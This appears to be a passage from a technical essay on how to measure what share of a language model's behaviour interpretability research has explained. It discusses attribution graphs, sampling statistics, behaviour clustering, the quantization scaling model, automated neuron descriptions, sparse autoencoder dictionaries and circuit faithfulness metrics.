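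A few months later, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, extended the graphs to cover part of this. Before normalisation, the score that a head gives to looking from one position to another is a product of the vectors at the two positions:

score = x(q)ᵀ · W · x(k)

Here x(q) is the vector at the position that attends, x(k) is the vector at the position it may attend to, and W is a matrix belonging to the head. Kamath and colleagues write each vector as a sum of features, a constant and an error, then multiply out. Each resulting term pairs a feature, the constant or the error at one position with one of these at the other, and the largest terms suggest why the head attended where it did.

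On the Aunt Sally prompt, they found heads that attend to names in general and to names of aunts and uncles in particular. When they removed the aunt-and-uncle features from what those heads could detect on the word "Sally", the model stopped repeating the name and predicted generic aunts' names. On the multiple-choice question, they found heads that attend to features marking a correct answer. Moving those features to a different option changed the model's answer.

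The extension has drawbacks. To keep track of which head does what, Kamath and colleagues replaced the transcoders with sparse autoencoders on the residual stream. As a result, contributions that pass through MLP layers no longer add up in a simple way and may hold only for the prompt being studied. The method also doesn't fully explain the final attention pattern. A head's attention is divided among positions, so it may attend to one word partly because the others scored low.

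They present the work as a first set of case studies, so it doesn't give a new success rate to replace the earlier figure of a quarter. The rate would probably rise if the team went back to the same prompts, since at least two of the old failures now have a partial explanation. The graph scores could fall, however, because including attention in the total also adds its error terms. A graph that used to score 0.8 might score less even though researchers understand more.

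*Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (Franco, Tassis and colleagues, 2026) addresses the same gap by tracing the signals that cause a head to attend from one token to another. But many graphs still leave attention out. For example, *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025), which uses a public transcoder for Google's small open model Gemma-2-2B, keeps the attention patterns frozen. Anyone comparing success rates or scores across such studies needs to check whether each study's explanation was meant to cover attention.

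### How many prompts are enough

A random sample still gives only an approximate answer. If researchers explain a share p of n prompts, a standard way to express the uncertainty is the Wilson interval:

(p + z²/2n ± z·√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95% interval, z is 1.96. With 25 successes in 100 prompts, the interval runs from about 18% to 34%. With 5 in 20, it runs from about 11% to 47%, and with 100 in 400, from about 21% to 29%. Halving the interval's width takes roughly four times as many prompts.

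"About a quarter" would fit any of these, so the missing sample size matters. Even if Lindsey and colleagues had given it, we could not learn much about ordinary use from the interval, because the formula assumes the prompts were drawn at random. The formula also assumes the grades are correct, but two graders who disagree about what counts as satisfying could easily differ by more than the width of the interval.

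The prompts also have to be independent. Suppose a team draws 100 tokens by taking ten from each of ten documents. If one token in a document is explicable, the others probably are too, since they share a subject and a style. If the grades of tokens in the same document have a correlation of 0.5, the 100 prompts carry about as much information as 18 independent ones, so the interval would be about as wide as the one for 5 in 20. Taking one token from each of 100 documents is better.

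At one or two hours each, 400 prompts would take 400 to 800 hours to read, before any validation, so automation may be the only practical way to do this regularly. *ADAG* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds the graphs, groups the features and describes the groups. The researchers ran it on a whole dataset of questions about state capitals. The circuit for these questions had already been traced by hand, which makes them a convenient test but also means that a success rate on them would be a poor guide to the system's performance on randomly drawn text.

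## Sampling behaviours

A random sample of prompts counts every prompt separately, even when the model handles a thousand of them in the same way. Researchers may prefer to count behaviours, such as making verbs agree with their subjects. One explanation can then cover many prompts, and a rare behaviour is as likely to be sampled as a common one. But sampling behaviours at random requires a list of them, and nobody has one for a real model.

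### One behaviour or four

Subject–verb agreement illustrates the difficulty. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager et al., 2025) looked for the circuits behind it in two small open models, using four kinds of sentence. In two, the verb directly followed its subject, either in a main clause ("the parents are") or inside a relative clause. In the other two, a relative clause or a prepositional phrase separated the subject from the verb ("the secretaries near the cars have").

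Sorting by mechanism probably gives two behaviours here, whereas a grammar book might list one and someone sorting prompts by syntax would list four. In both models, the circuits for the two kinds of sentence with intervening words shared over 85% of their features. They overlapped less with the other two circuits, which had similar structures to each other.

The percentage depends on how finely researchers divide behaviours. Suppose a list has ten behaviours and researchers have explained only agreement, which gives a figure of 10%. If someone splits agreement into four behaviours, the list has 13 entries, four of them explained, and the figure rises to 31% although nobody has learned anything new about the model.

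Weighting behaviours by use removes most of the effect of how finely they are divided. If agreement accounts for 8% of a model's predictions, it adds 8% to the total whether it is listed as one behaviour or four. But the division still matters if explanations are graded pass or fail. Suppose an explanation works for three kinds of sentence, which together make up 6% of predictions, and fails for a fourth, which makes up 2%. Listing the four kinds separately gives 6%, while listing them as one behaviour gives either 0% or 8%, depending on whether the grader passes an explanation that fails for one kind. Narrower behaviours are also easier to explain. If the list is so fine that every prompt is its own behaviour, the researchers are back to sampling prompts.

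Researchers can also sample behaviours in proportion to their use without listing them all. They draw a token at random, decide which other tokens belong to the same behaviour, and try to explain the whole group. They need only a rule for deciding whether two tokens belong together.

### Grouping tokens by how the model predicts them

One rule is that two tokens belong together if the model predicts them in the same way. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, tried to apply this rule automatically. They took 10,000 tokens from the Pile that Pythia-70M predicted correctly with at least 90% confidence (a loss under 0.1). For each token they computed the gradient, a list of how much the loss on that token would change if each parameter changed slightly. If the model relies on the same parameters for two tokens, their gradients should point in similar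 directions. They measured the angle between every pair of gradients, then grouped the tokens with a standard clustering algorithm.

One of 400 groups contained tokens that continue a numerical sequence. In most groups, the model predicted the same token every time, though usually for a coherent reason. Michaud and colleagues read through groups by hand and judged many, but not all, coherent. They give no count. The method groups examples but doesn't identify circuits, so there were none to check. They say the groups don't explain the skills and only supply examples for further study.

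The list is also incomplete by design. It leaves out every incorrect or low-confidence prediction. It also leaves out many tokens that the model could copy from earlier in the passage, because these were common and the method grouped them badly, although copying may be one of the model's most frequent behaviours.

Marks and colleagues added the missing step of finding a circuit for each group, and no part of their process required a hand-written task. They used the same model and up to 100,000 tokens, filtered in much the same way. Besides gradients, they tried grouping tokens by the model's activations and by how much each sparse autoencoder feature affected the prediction. For each group, they then estimated how setting each feature to zero would change the probability of the correct tokens, and kept the features with the largest effects, along with large error terms.

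The result was thousands of circuits, which Marks and colleagues put on a public website without labels for the features. They call evaluating them an important open problem. They annotated two in full, so people had read at most about one circuit in a thousand. Both of those turned out to combine several mechanisms, although each group had looked like a single behaviour:

- Cluster 382 contains sequences such as "Chapter 1, Chapter 2, Chapter 3". The circuit has general features for what comes next in a series, along with narrow ones that respond when a particular number has already followed the same word.
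- Cluster 475 contains predictions of "to" before a verb. One mechanism handles words that can come directly before it, as in "they were excited to", and another handles objects, as in "they asked us to".

Reading a random sample of 100 of the circuits would show how common such mixtures are and give a fraction understood for this sampling frame, but Marks and colleagues report no such sample. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (2024) later reused the examples in cluster 382 to find out what activates one particular feature, which extends the original analysis but does not check it.

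### Merging and splitting mechanisms by mistake

In *Data-Driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models*, Rai, Geva and Yao (2026) tested how easily one circuit can hide the fact that a dataset mixes two behaviours. They searched for a single circuit in Llama-3.1-8B using a dataset that was half addition problems and half questions about which object is in which box. They scored circuits for faithfulness, where 1 means that the circuit alone matches the full model and 0 means that it does no better than an empty circuit. The combined circuit scored 0.92 on addition and 0.70 on the boxes. The circuit for addition alone scored −0.17 on the boxes, and the circuit for the boxes alone scored 0.12 on addition. A researcher who had only the mixed dataset could easily have reported a single behaviour with one faithful circuit.

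They then looked for the same thing within single tasks. They wrote 32 variants of four common tasks, changing the syntax, the complexity or the kind of words, and found a circuit for each variant. Across three models, they compared 136 pairs of variants to see whether each variant's circuit also worked on the other variant. Both circuits did in 43 pairs, only one did in 86, and neither did in seven. In one model, the circuit for questions about the first object in a list had a faithfulness of 0.93 on those questions, but only 0.27 on questions about the eighth.

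The number of behaviours still depends on when two variants count as one. Requiring each variant's circuit to transfer to the other merges 43 pairs, while requiring transfer in at least one direction merges 129. A one-way transfer may mean that one mechanism includes the other, or that two different mechanisms overlap.

Rai, Geva and Yao propose grouping a task's examples before searching for circuits, to separate the different mechanisms a model may use for the task. They score how much each connection in the model contributes to the answer on each example, cluster the examples by these scores, and find a circuit for each cluster. The method no longer assumes that each task has a single mechanism, but the examples still come from tasks that people wrote by hand.

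On mixtures of different tasks, each cluster contained examples from only one task. Within tasks, the method largely separated the variants in all seven pairs where neither circuit transferred. The resulting circuits showed a clear division of labour in four of those pairs, compared with two pairs for circuits from a random split. On the other 129 pairs, the clusters were not consistently better than random splits. The researchers checked the clusters against the known variants and scored the circuits automatically, but left identifying what each cluster represents to future research.

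The opposite mistake is to count one mechanism many times. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu et al., 2026) studied how models continue a repeated sequence, using tokens from four frequency bands, from rare to common in the training data, and a mixed set. Three runs for each set in each of five Pythia models produced 75 circuits, 15 per model.

The circuits differed in structure, and those for rare tokens were larger. But connections that appeared only in the circuit for one frequency band also helped on the others. In every model above 70 million parameters, a core shared by the circuits for most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Makou and colleagues found no reliable evidence that the model copies rare and common tokens by different computations, though they didn't test for differences at the level of features. Someone counting structures could therefore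 list up to 15 behaviours where the model probably has one.

How similar circuits look, both between tasks and between examples of one task, also depends on the size of their parts. Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, compared circuits made of attention heads and whole MLP layers with circuits made of single neurons, on six tasks and five models. With the larger parts, examples of the same task gave consistent circuits, but ablating a task's own circuit hurt accuracy about as much as ablating another task's. Neuron circuits were more specific to their task but much less consistent across its examples.

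In the automatic methods, the grain also depends on a setting. Michaud and colleagues tried many numbers of clusters because they had no way to know the right one. Marks and colleagues chose the number that gave the most clusters covering more than one context. Rai, Geva and Yao used a statistical rule to choose the number for mixtures of tasks, but the rule split variants within a task too finely, so for those they fixed the number in advance. *Shared Semantics, Divergent Mechanisms* (Cho, Roh and Kim, 2026) clusters a model's possible continuations of a text by both meaning and mechanism, with the fineness of the clusters as one of the terms its method trades off. All of these choices are reasonable, but they affect how many behaviours are counted, so when a team reports "300 of 1,000 behaviours explained", the 1,000 is partly a result of its own choices.

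### How much the most common skills would cover

Michaud and colleagues' theory suggests a way to estimate coverage without a list. They suppose that prediction depends on separate skills, which they call quanta, that a model either has or lacks. Some skills are useful far more often than others, and models learn the most useful first. If the frequencies follow a power law, the k-th most used skill accounts for a share

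p(k) = k^−(1+α) / ζ(1+α)

of all uses. Here α sets how quickly the frequencies fall, and ζ(1+α) is the sum of k^−(1+α) over all k, which makes the shares add up to 1. Adding up the shares of the first n skills gives their coverage, which for large n is approximately

coverage(n) ≈ 1 − n^−α / (α·ζ(1+α))

Under the theory, α can also be measured from how loss falls with model size. If every skill takes up the same number of parameters, the number of skills a model learns, n, is proportional to its size. The remaining avoidable loss comes from skills the model hasn't learned, whose total share of uses shrinks as n^−α, so this loss should fall with model size at the same exponent. Michaud and colleagues measured an exponent of 0.083 on six Pythia models, leaving out a seventh, larger model because it didn't fit the curve.

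The table gives the coverage for this value, for a round 0.1, and for 0.24, the value estimated from the sizes of their token clusters.

| Most common skills explained | α = 0.083 | α = 0.1 | α = 0.24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 35% | 40% | 71% |
| 1,000 | 46% | 53% | 83% |
| 1,000,000 | 70% | 76% | 97% |
| Skills needed to cover 90% | about 600 billion | about 6 billion | about 8,400 |

Explaining a hundred skills would account for a surprisingly large share of the model's behaviour, but at the lower exponents, explaining much more would be nearly impossible. With α at 0.083, going from 1,000 explained skills to a million adds only 24 percentage points.

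These percentages are shares of all the uses of every skill that would help to predict text, including skills the model doesn't have. To measure the model's own behaviour, we should leave those skills out. If a model has learned exactly the first million skills, and α is 0.083, the top 1,000 account for 46/70, or about 66%, of the uses of the skills it has, and the top 100 account for half.

The table can't be used to convert the number of published circuits into coverage, because it assumes that researchers explained the most common skills, whereas they choose tasks mainly because the tasks are convenient to study. With α at 0.083, a hundred skills drawn at random from the top 10,000 would cover about 0.6% of uses on average, compared with 35% for the hundred most common skills. A hundred skills ranked near the millionth place would cover about 0.0003%.

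A few very common skills can matter more than all the rest. The most common skill alone would account for about 8% of uses. Continuing a repeated sequence, which researchers have explained in some models, could be among the most common. Nobody knows where indirect object identification ranks, but sentences that require it are probably not very common in ordinary text.

### Does the power law describe language models?

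Michaud and colleagues tested the theory on an artificial task with 500 separate subtasks whose frequencies followed a power law. Small networks learned each subtask fairly suddenly, roughly in order of frequency, while the average loss fell smoothly. This is a useful proof of concept, but the researchers had built the separate skills and the power law into the data.

The evidence for separate skills in real language models is mixed. The researchers compared the loss on individual tokens across Pythia models of different sizes. For some tokens, the loss dropped suddenly at a particular size, as it should under the theory if predicting the token requires one skill. For most tokens, it fell at several sizes. The researchers suggest that these tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may instead be gradual. They say their riskiest assumption is probably that everything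 models learn is discrete. Even the sudden drops could be noise, since they had only one training run for each size.

A model may acquire a skill over time even when its loss drops suddenly. *Quiet Feature Learning in Algorithmic Tasks* (2025) describes models that gradually learn internal features for a task before abruptly mastering it.

If most predictions need several skills, the share of skill uses that researchers have explained can be much higher than the share of predictions they can fully explain. Suppose each prediction needs three skills, and researchers have explained the skills behind 46% of uses. If the three skills are independent, researchers can fully explain only 0.46³, or about 10%, of predictions. This figure would be higher if skills tend to occur together, and lower if predictions need more skills.

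Skills may also build on one another. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) criticises the quantization model for treating skills as independent and additive, and notes that the clusters often don't match skills that people can interpret. Minniti, Kulanthaivelu and Sproat (2026), in *Neural Dynamics as the Composition of Quantized Units*, extend the theory to allow for dependence between skills. In their version, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to its difficulty given what the model already knows, divided by the skill's frequency.

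Minniti and colleagues tested this on artificial logic tasks in which one function (the child) can build on another (the parent). When examples of the child were only 1.1 times as common as examples of the parent, networks learned the parent first, which is consistent with building the child on it. When they were five times as common, networks learned most of the children first, apparently by a direct shortcut. So the same two functions may share a skill in one network and use separate skills in another, depending on the training data. They also trained a transformer to write numbers as English words, but did not test the theory on a general language model.

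The measured exponent is weak evidence for the power law in skills, because other processes can produce the same curve. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (2026) derives the falling loss from two statistical properties of text. It also cites experiments by Barkeshli and colleagues in which loss followed a power law although the data, such as random walks on graphs, had no explicit power law. *From Zipf's Law to Neural Scaling through Heaps' Law and Hilberg's Hypothesis* (2025) derives the same kind of curve from the growth of vocabulary. If one of these accounts is right, the exponent of 0.083 may be unrelated to how often models use particular skills. Researchers still use the quantization model. *Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining* (2026) derives a scaling law from it, but assumes the separate skills and the power law without testing them.

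The theory also predicts how loss should fall during training, but less accurately. If the time to learn a skill is inversely proportional to its frequency, the exponent for training steps should be α/(1+α), or 0.077 for the Pythia models. Michaud and colleagues measured values between 0.037 and 0.06. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) reports that the theory usually errs in the other direction, predicting too small an exponent. Working backwards from the Pythia training curves gives an α between 0.038 and 0.064, which would lower the coverage of the top 1,000 skills from 46% to between 25% and 38%.

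The sizes of the token clusters offer a more direct test. When Michaud and colleagues sorted the clusters from largest to smallest, the sizes between ranks 100 and 1,000 fell with a slope of about −1.24, compared with the −1.083 predicted by the theory. They put the uncertainty at 0.2 or more and considered the two values compatible. That is fair, but with so much uncertainty the clusters barely constrain coverage. An error of 0.2 in either direction allows values of α from 0.04 to 0.44, which would mean the top 1,000 skills cover anywhere from 26% to 96% of uses.

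The uncertainty may be even larger. The same procedure gave a slope of about −1.1 on an artificial task where the true slope was known to be −1.4. The clusters also contain only confident, correct predictions, with most of the copying removed, so even an exact slope would describe only that part of the model's behaviour.

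## Sampling neurons, attention heads and features

Researchers can list all of a model's neurons and attention heads, so they can describe every one, or a random sample, without first deciding where one behaviour ends and another begins. They still have to decide what counts as an adequate description.

### Describing every neuron

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, gave the job to another language model. They had GPT-4 describe the neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest version of GPT-2. GPT-4 looked at passages that strongly activated a neuron and wrote a short description of what they had in common. The Decoder, a news site, gives an example: "Fires when referring to movies, characters, and entertainment". GPT-4 then used only the description to guess how active the neuron would be on each token of some text. The score is the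 correlation between the guesses and the real activations:

score = cov(guess, real) / (sd(guess) · sd(real))

A score of 1 means the guesses have a perfect positive linear relationship with the real activations, and 0 means they have no linear relationship. At 0.8, a straight-line fit based on the guesses would account for 64% (0.8²) of the variance in the activations tested.

OpenAI says that its researchers described all 307,200 neurons and that the descriptions of over 1,000 of them, about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8. The vast majority of descriptions scored poorly, and most of the well-described neurons were not very interesting.

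The 0.3% figure depends on how well GPT-4 describes neurons, as well as on the neurons in GPT-2. Scores rose when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its descriptions, and people still wrote better descriptions. A low score can therefore mean either that a neuron has no short description or that GPT-4 failed to find one.

A high score doesn't guarantee that a description is accurate either. OpenAI says the best descriptions account for most of a neuron's "top-activating behavior", which leaves out its weaker activations. If a neuron responds strongly to film titles and weakly to postcodes, a description that mentions only films could still score well. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* put the descriptions through two stricter tests. The first checked whether a neuron activates on all the texts that refer to the described concept and on no others.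 The second checked whether changing the neuron's activity changes how the model handles the concept. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates on the first test, and the second found little or no causal effect.

The descriptions also cover only what activates a neuron. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that activates on full stops. Its description would be the same whether it made the model start the next word with a capital letter or added one to a count of sentences. *ADAG* addresses this by describing each neuron twice, once by the text that activates it and once by the continuations it makes more or less likely. The second description applies to a particular dataset, so it may not hold elsewhere.

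Researchers have since used the same kind of scoring on newer models. *Self-Ablating Transformers* (2025) scored every neuron in one small model, because time and money ruled out doing more. *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) instead scored 800 randomly drawn neurons from each of three groups, those that respond to images, to text and to both. Average scores were 0.16 for the image neurons and about 0.24 for the other two groups. The researchers drew only from neurons they had classed as high-confidence and tested the descriptions only on inputs that strongly activated the neurons, so a random sample of all neurons and inputs might well score lower.

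Some newer methods, such as *NeuronScope* (2026) for Llama-3.1-8B, give a neuron more than one description. An earlier automatic method had linked one neuron in layer 5 to parts of certain American names, while *NeuronScope* links it to the names of towns and cities anywhere in the world. The percentage of neurons counted as understood could therefore depend on which method is used.

### A survey of every attention head

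GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, few enough for a person to look at each one. *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs* (2024) examines all of them and estimates that at least 90% have several unrelated roles.

For this survey, the researchers trained a sparse autoencoder on the combined output of the heads in each layer. They calculated how much each head contributes to writing each feature, then looked at the ten features most strongly tied to each head. For 14 heads (9.7%), all ten features were related. The remaining 130 heads make up the "at least 90%". In eight of those, only one or two features didn't fit, and counting these heads as having a single role would lower the estimate to 85%.

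Ten related features are only weak evidence that an attention head has a single role, because an eleventh might be unrelated. Unrelated features are better evidence that a head has several roles. For example, the features of one head in layer 10 suggested that it both copies numbers and completes web addresses. When the researchers ablated the heads in that layer one at a time, removing this head was unusually harmful on both kinds of prompt.

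Every head has a description, so coverage is 100% by a very loose standard. The researchers call the method a rough heuristic that probably misses part of what each head does. They also found that some heads from the indirect object identification circuit had no features related to that task, possibly because the task is not their main function.

Automatic methods can also label heads. One method, described in the survey *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions* (2025), measures how strongly a head carries out a relation chosen in advance, such as mapping a country to its capital. It can't find a role that nobody thought to include. HeadVis, a tool described in Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread, plots heads by various measures so that researchers can pick out the extreme ones, which are often interpretable. This is a good way to find heads to study, but it doesn't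 give a random sample.

### How much of one head researchers have explained

McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, studied a single head in far more detail. They tried to explain what L10H7, head 7 in layer 10 of GPT-2 small, does across the model's whole training distribution. They thought their account was the most complete description yet of a language model component's role.

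The head's main role is to stop the model from repeating words it shouldn't. After "All's fair in love and", earlier parts of the model predict "love", because it has just appeared. L10H7 attends back to "love" and lowers its probability, which raises the probability of "war".

To measure how much of the head this explains, McDougall and colleagues built a stripped-down version that could do little else. At each position, it keeps what the head reads from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model most expects to come next, and replaces the rest with averages. From what remains, it keeps only the part that makes each of those tokens less likely. They then compared the model's predictions with the original ones, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

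D = Σ p(i) · log(p(i)/q(i))

Here p(i) is the probability that the original model gives to token i, and q(i) is the probability after the change. D is 0 if the predictions are identical. The share explained is

E = 1 − D(stripped-down head) / D(head replaced by its average)

with both divergences averaged over OpenWebText, a public imitation of GPT-2's training data. The result was 76.9%. If replacing the head's direct effect with an average disturbs the predictions by 100 units, using the stripped-down head disturbs them by about 23.

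The denominator is how much the output changes when one head's direct effect on it is removed. This excludes the head's influence through later layers, although McDougall and colleagues found that most of the head's effect on the loss was direct. They also reported other measures, which differ widely.

| What the researchers measured | Share explained |
|---|---|
| Divergence (main result) | 76.9% |
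| Divergence on the 1% of tokens where the head matters most | 88.1% |
| Average change in loss, with gains and losses cancelling | 82% |
| Average size of the change in loss, without cancelling | 45% |
| Divergence, with attention recomputed from the predicted tokens alone | 25% |
| The same, with related words and fitted corrections added | 61% |

The two loss figures differ so much partly because the head worsens predictions almost as often as it improves them. A stripped-down head can match the full head's average effect while differing from it on many individual tokens.

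The last two rows test whether the explanation accounts for where the head attends. The main test uses the head's real attention weights on the tokens it keeps, so the explanation doesn't have to account for how large those weights are. When the researchers recomputed the weights using only how strongly the model was predicting each token, the share fell to 25%. It rose to 61% when they also counted related words, such as "prison" and "prisons", and fitted two corrections for every token in the vocabulary. They acknowledge that they can't say precisely when, or how strongly, the head will suppress a token.

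The same kind of ablation preserved more than 50% of the effect of many other heads in the last three layers, though none reached the 76.9% measured for L10H7. Some of that 76.9% may therefore be due to how much the ablation leaves intact.

One head is 0.69% of GPT-2 small's 144 attention heads. Multiplying that by 76.9% gives 0.53% of the heads explained, and the lowest and highest results for the whole dataset give 0.17% and 0.57%. These figures weight every head equally and leave out the MLP layers.

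Researchers also may not be able to explain 77% of any other head. They had already noticed L10H7 in earlier circuit studies because it pushed against the right answer, and it turned out to have one main role. If the survey is right, most heads have several. Analysing, say, 20 of the 144 heads in the same way, chosen at random, would give a better estimate.

### Drawing features from a dictionary

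If most heads and many neurons have several roles, features may be better units to count. A sparse autoencoder learns a set of features called its dictionary. Researchers can sample features from the dictionary at random, look at the passages that activate each one, and record how many have a clear meaning.

*Attention SAEs Scale to GPT-2 Small* reports a check of the first 30 features from each layer. Features in a dictionary are usually in arbitrary order, so this should be much like sampling at random. In most layers the majority were interpretable, often 80% or more. If 24 of 30 features are interpretable, the Wilson interval runs from about 63% to 90%, so small differences between layers could easily be due to chance.

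This percentage leaves out dead features, which never or almost never activate. If a dictionary has 1,000 features, 300 of them dead, and people can interpret 80% of the rest, they can interpret 560 features, or 56% of the dictionary. Leaving out dead features is reasonable, since they do little or nothing, but the number of dead features should appear next to the percentage.

A larger problem is that a sparse autoencoder's dictionary may omit many of the model's concepts. A random sample of its features estimates what share of the dictionary is readable, but gives no information about what the autoencoder missed. Suppose 9,000 of a dictionary's 10,000 features are readable, and each readable feature matches a different concept in the model. The readable share is 90%, but those features cover 45% of the model's concepts if it uses 20,000, and only 0.9% if it uses a million.

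A sparse autoencoder can lack features for important concepts. Sharkey and colleagues cite work in which autoencoders trained on ordinary web-style text generally had no good feature for refusing harmful requests, while those trained on chats did. A safety team could find nearly every feature of a web-trained autoencoder readable and still have no feature for the behaviour it most wanted to monitor.

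In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) trained four leading kinds of sparse autoencoder on artificial data made from a known set of features. Three of the four recovered only 7% to 9% of the true features, although they explained about 71% of the variance in the data. The experiment shows that a sparse autoencoder can reconstruct data well while missing most of the underlying features. The share recovered could be higher or lower in a real language model, where nobody knows the true features.

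Researchers could in principle estimate how many features a model has by comparing the features that two sparse autoencoders find. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in a similar way. They catch some, mark them, release them, and count how many marked fish turn up in a second catch. If each autoencoder finds 10,000 features and 5,000 of these are found by both, the estimated total is 10,000 × 10,000 / 5,000, or 20,000. This assumes that every feature is equally easy to find. If both autoencoders find the common features and miss the rare ones, the overlap will be too large and the estimate too low.

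Matching features between dictionaries is also difficult, because the number of features depends partly on the size of the dictionary. In feature splitting, one feature in a small dictionary becomes several narrower ones in a larger dictionary. For example, a feature for dogs might become separate features for terriers, poodles and so on. The readable share can then rise even though nobody has learned more about the model. Suppose 60 of 100 features are readable, and in a larger dictionary ten of the readable ones split into ten each. Then 150 of 190 are readable, and the share rises from 60% to 79%. Sharkey and colleagues note that researchers disagree about whether splitting is a problem, since the narrower features may be real. But a dictionary split so far that it had one feature for every piece of data would explain nothing.

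Weighting features by how often they are active would remove most of the effect of splitting, just as weighting by use does for behaviours. It would not help with absorption, in which a general feature fails to activate on some cases because a narrower feature activates on them instead. For example, a feature that seems to mean "words beginning with S" might not activate on "snake". A grader who sees only passages where the feature is active will pass the label, because it looks right on those passages. Barez and colleagues list splitting and absorption in their survey, along with duplicate features and features that change when researchers retrain the sparse autoencoder from a different random start.

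### Readable features in random networks

A readable feature may also reflect the text rather than anything the model has learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on versions of those models with random parameters, which are useless at predicting text.

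In one study, Llama 3.1 70B described 100 features sampled from each sparse autoencoder. The same model then used each description to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were ones that activated the feature. The score is the probability that the model ranks a random correctly marked passage above a random incorrectly marked one, so guessing gives 0.5.

In many settings, the random models scored about as well as the trained ones. The difference was clearer in the smallest models and narrowed in larger ones. This fits with Heap and colleagues' account of an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, in which the scores separated trained one-layer models from random ones.

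This result is plausible because a random network starts with the same vector every time it receives the word "serendipitous", and its layers may preserve much of that pattern. A sparse autoencoder can therefore learn a feature for the word, and the description "activates on 'serendipitous'" will be correct. When Heap and colleagues used a new random vector for each occurrence of a token, the scores fell to near chance.

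They did find a difference in how many tokens each feature responds to. They measured this with entropy:

H = −Σ p(t) · log p(t)

where p(t) is the share of a feature's total activation that falls on token t. H is 0 for a feature that responds to one token and about 2.1 for one that responds equally to eight. In trained models, features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. In random models, they stayed close to single tokens. A census could therefore require features to respond to more than a word or two, but high entropy is not enough by itself. It was also high when every token occurrence had a new random vector, where the features meant nothing.

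Korznikov and colleagues made a related comparison in 2026, but they randomised the sparse autoencoder rather than the language model. They fixed at random values either the directions of the features or the pattern of when the features activate. These baselines scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for fully trained sparse autoencoders. On a scale where the baseline is 0 and a perfect score is 1, the trained ones score (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87), or about 0.23. This rescaling is rough, but it gives a better idea of what training added than 0.90 does. The baselines also did almost as well at detecting concepts (0.69 against 0.72) and slightly better at editing the model's behaviour (0.73 against 0.72).

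Heap and colleagues say that some features of trained models clearly come from learned computation. But a claim such as "80% of features are readable" is hard to interpret without the same percentage for a random baseline, which could also be close to 80%.

### Explaining the parts and how they combine

Even a correct description of every part of a model would not explain how the parts work together. In *Explanation Beyond Intuition*, Merry, Riddle and Warren (2025) distinguish two percentages for models of any kind. Structural coverage is the share of a model's parts that have a verified explanation. Compositional coverage is the same share for the places where parts combine. They call the pair a model's explainedness and count a model as fully explained only if both are 100%.

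In their example, one part of a medical model computes a risk from age and another computes a risk from blood pressure. Suppose these are 2 and 3 for some patient. The model outputs 5 if it adds them and 6 if it multiplies them. Someone who understood both parts perfectly still couldn't predict the output without knowing which operation the model uses.

Both percentages can reach 100% in a small model. Merry and colleagues fully explain PREDICT, a statistical model that clinicians in New Zealand use to estimate the risk of cardiovascular disease.

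Every part of a transformer adds its output to the residual stream, but this doesn't by itself explain how the parts combine, because later parts respond nonlinearly to that sum. For example, attention head L10H7 acts only when earlier parts are predicting a word that has already appeared. Predicting the head's output therefore requires an account of those earlier parts as well as a description of the head.

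McDougall and colleagues studied this in the indirect object identification circuit. They ablated the three main heads that copy the correct name to the output and measured how later parts of the model compensated. L10H7 and a similar head in layer 11 accounted for 39% of the compensation, because they suppress copied names and the ablation left them less to suppress. Other heads compensated by starting to copy the name themselves, which the researchers could only partly explain. Someone who described each head separately in the intact model would probably have missed both effects.

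GPT-2 small has 9,504 pairs of attention heads in which one is in an earlier layer and could influence the other, before counting larger groups or MLP layers. Researchers who follow Merry and colleagues don't have to explain every pair separately, because they can group parts into a hierarchy and explain how each group combines. But compositional coverage then depends on the grouping. Joining the 144 heads two at a time gives 143 combinations to explain, while joining all 12 heads in each layer at once and then joining the 12 layers gives 13. A team that has worked out how two heads combine has explained one of the 143 combinations in the first hierarchy and none of the 13 in the second.

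## Scoring a circuit on its own task

A circuit describes how several parts of a model work together, usually on only one task. To score it, researchers run the model on that task with the circuit's parts working normally and the rest ablated, then divide the resulting performance by the full model's. Because the score covers only that task, a circuit can score 90% even if the task is a tiny share of what the model does.

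### Keeping the circuit and ablating the rest

*Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) traced indirect object identification in GPT-2 small to a circuit of 26 attention heads. On the prompt about Ann and Tom, which should end in "Ann", some of these heads detect that "Tom" has appeared twice. Others use this information to steer attention away from "Tom", and the last group, the name movers, copies "Ann" to the output.

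The performance measure was the logit of the right name minus the logit of the wrong one. A logit is the number a model gives a token before converting it to a probability, and the difference between two logits is the natural logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities. The full model's average difference was 3.56, so on a typical prompt it gave the right name about 35 times the probability of the wrong one. The circuit's average was 3.10, which is 87% of the full model's. The circuit looks worse when the scores are converted to ratios of probabilities, because its ratio is about 22, only 63% of the full model's 35.

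Researchers often subtract a baseline as well:

faithfulness = (F(C) − F(∅)) / (F(M) − F(∅))

F is average performance on the task, C is the circuit, M is the full model, and ∅ is an empty circuit, with everything ablated. The empty circuit's score is the baseline, which matters when guessing already gives a fair score. Suppose the full model picks the correct name out of two 99% of the time, the circuit 90% and the empty circuit 50%. The circuit's accuracy is 91% of the full model's, but its faithfulness is 82%, because faithfulness subtracts the 50% baseline from both accuracies before dividing.

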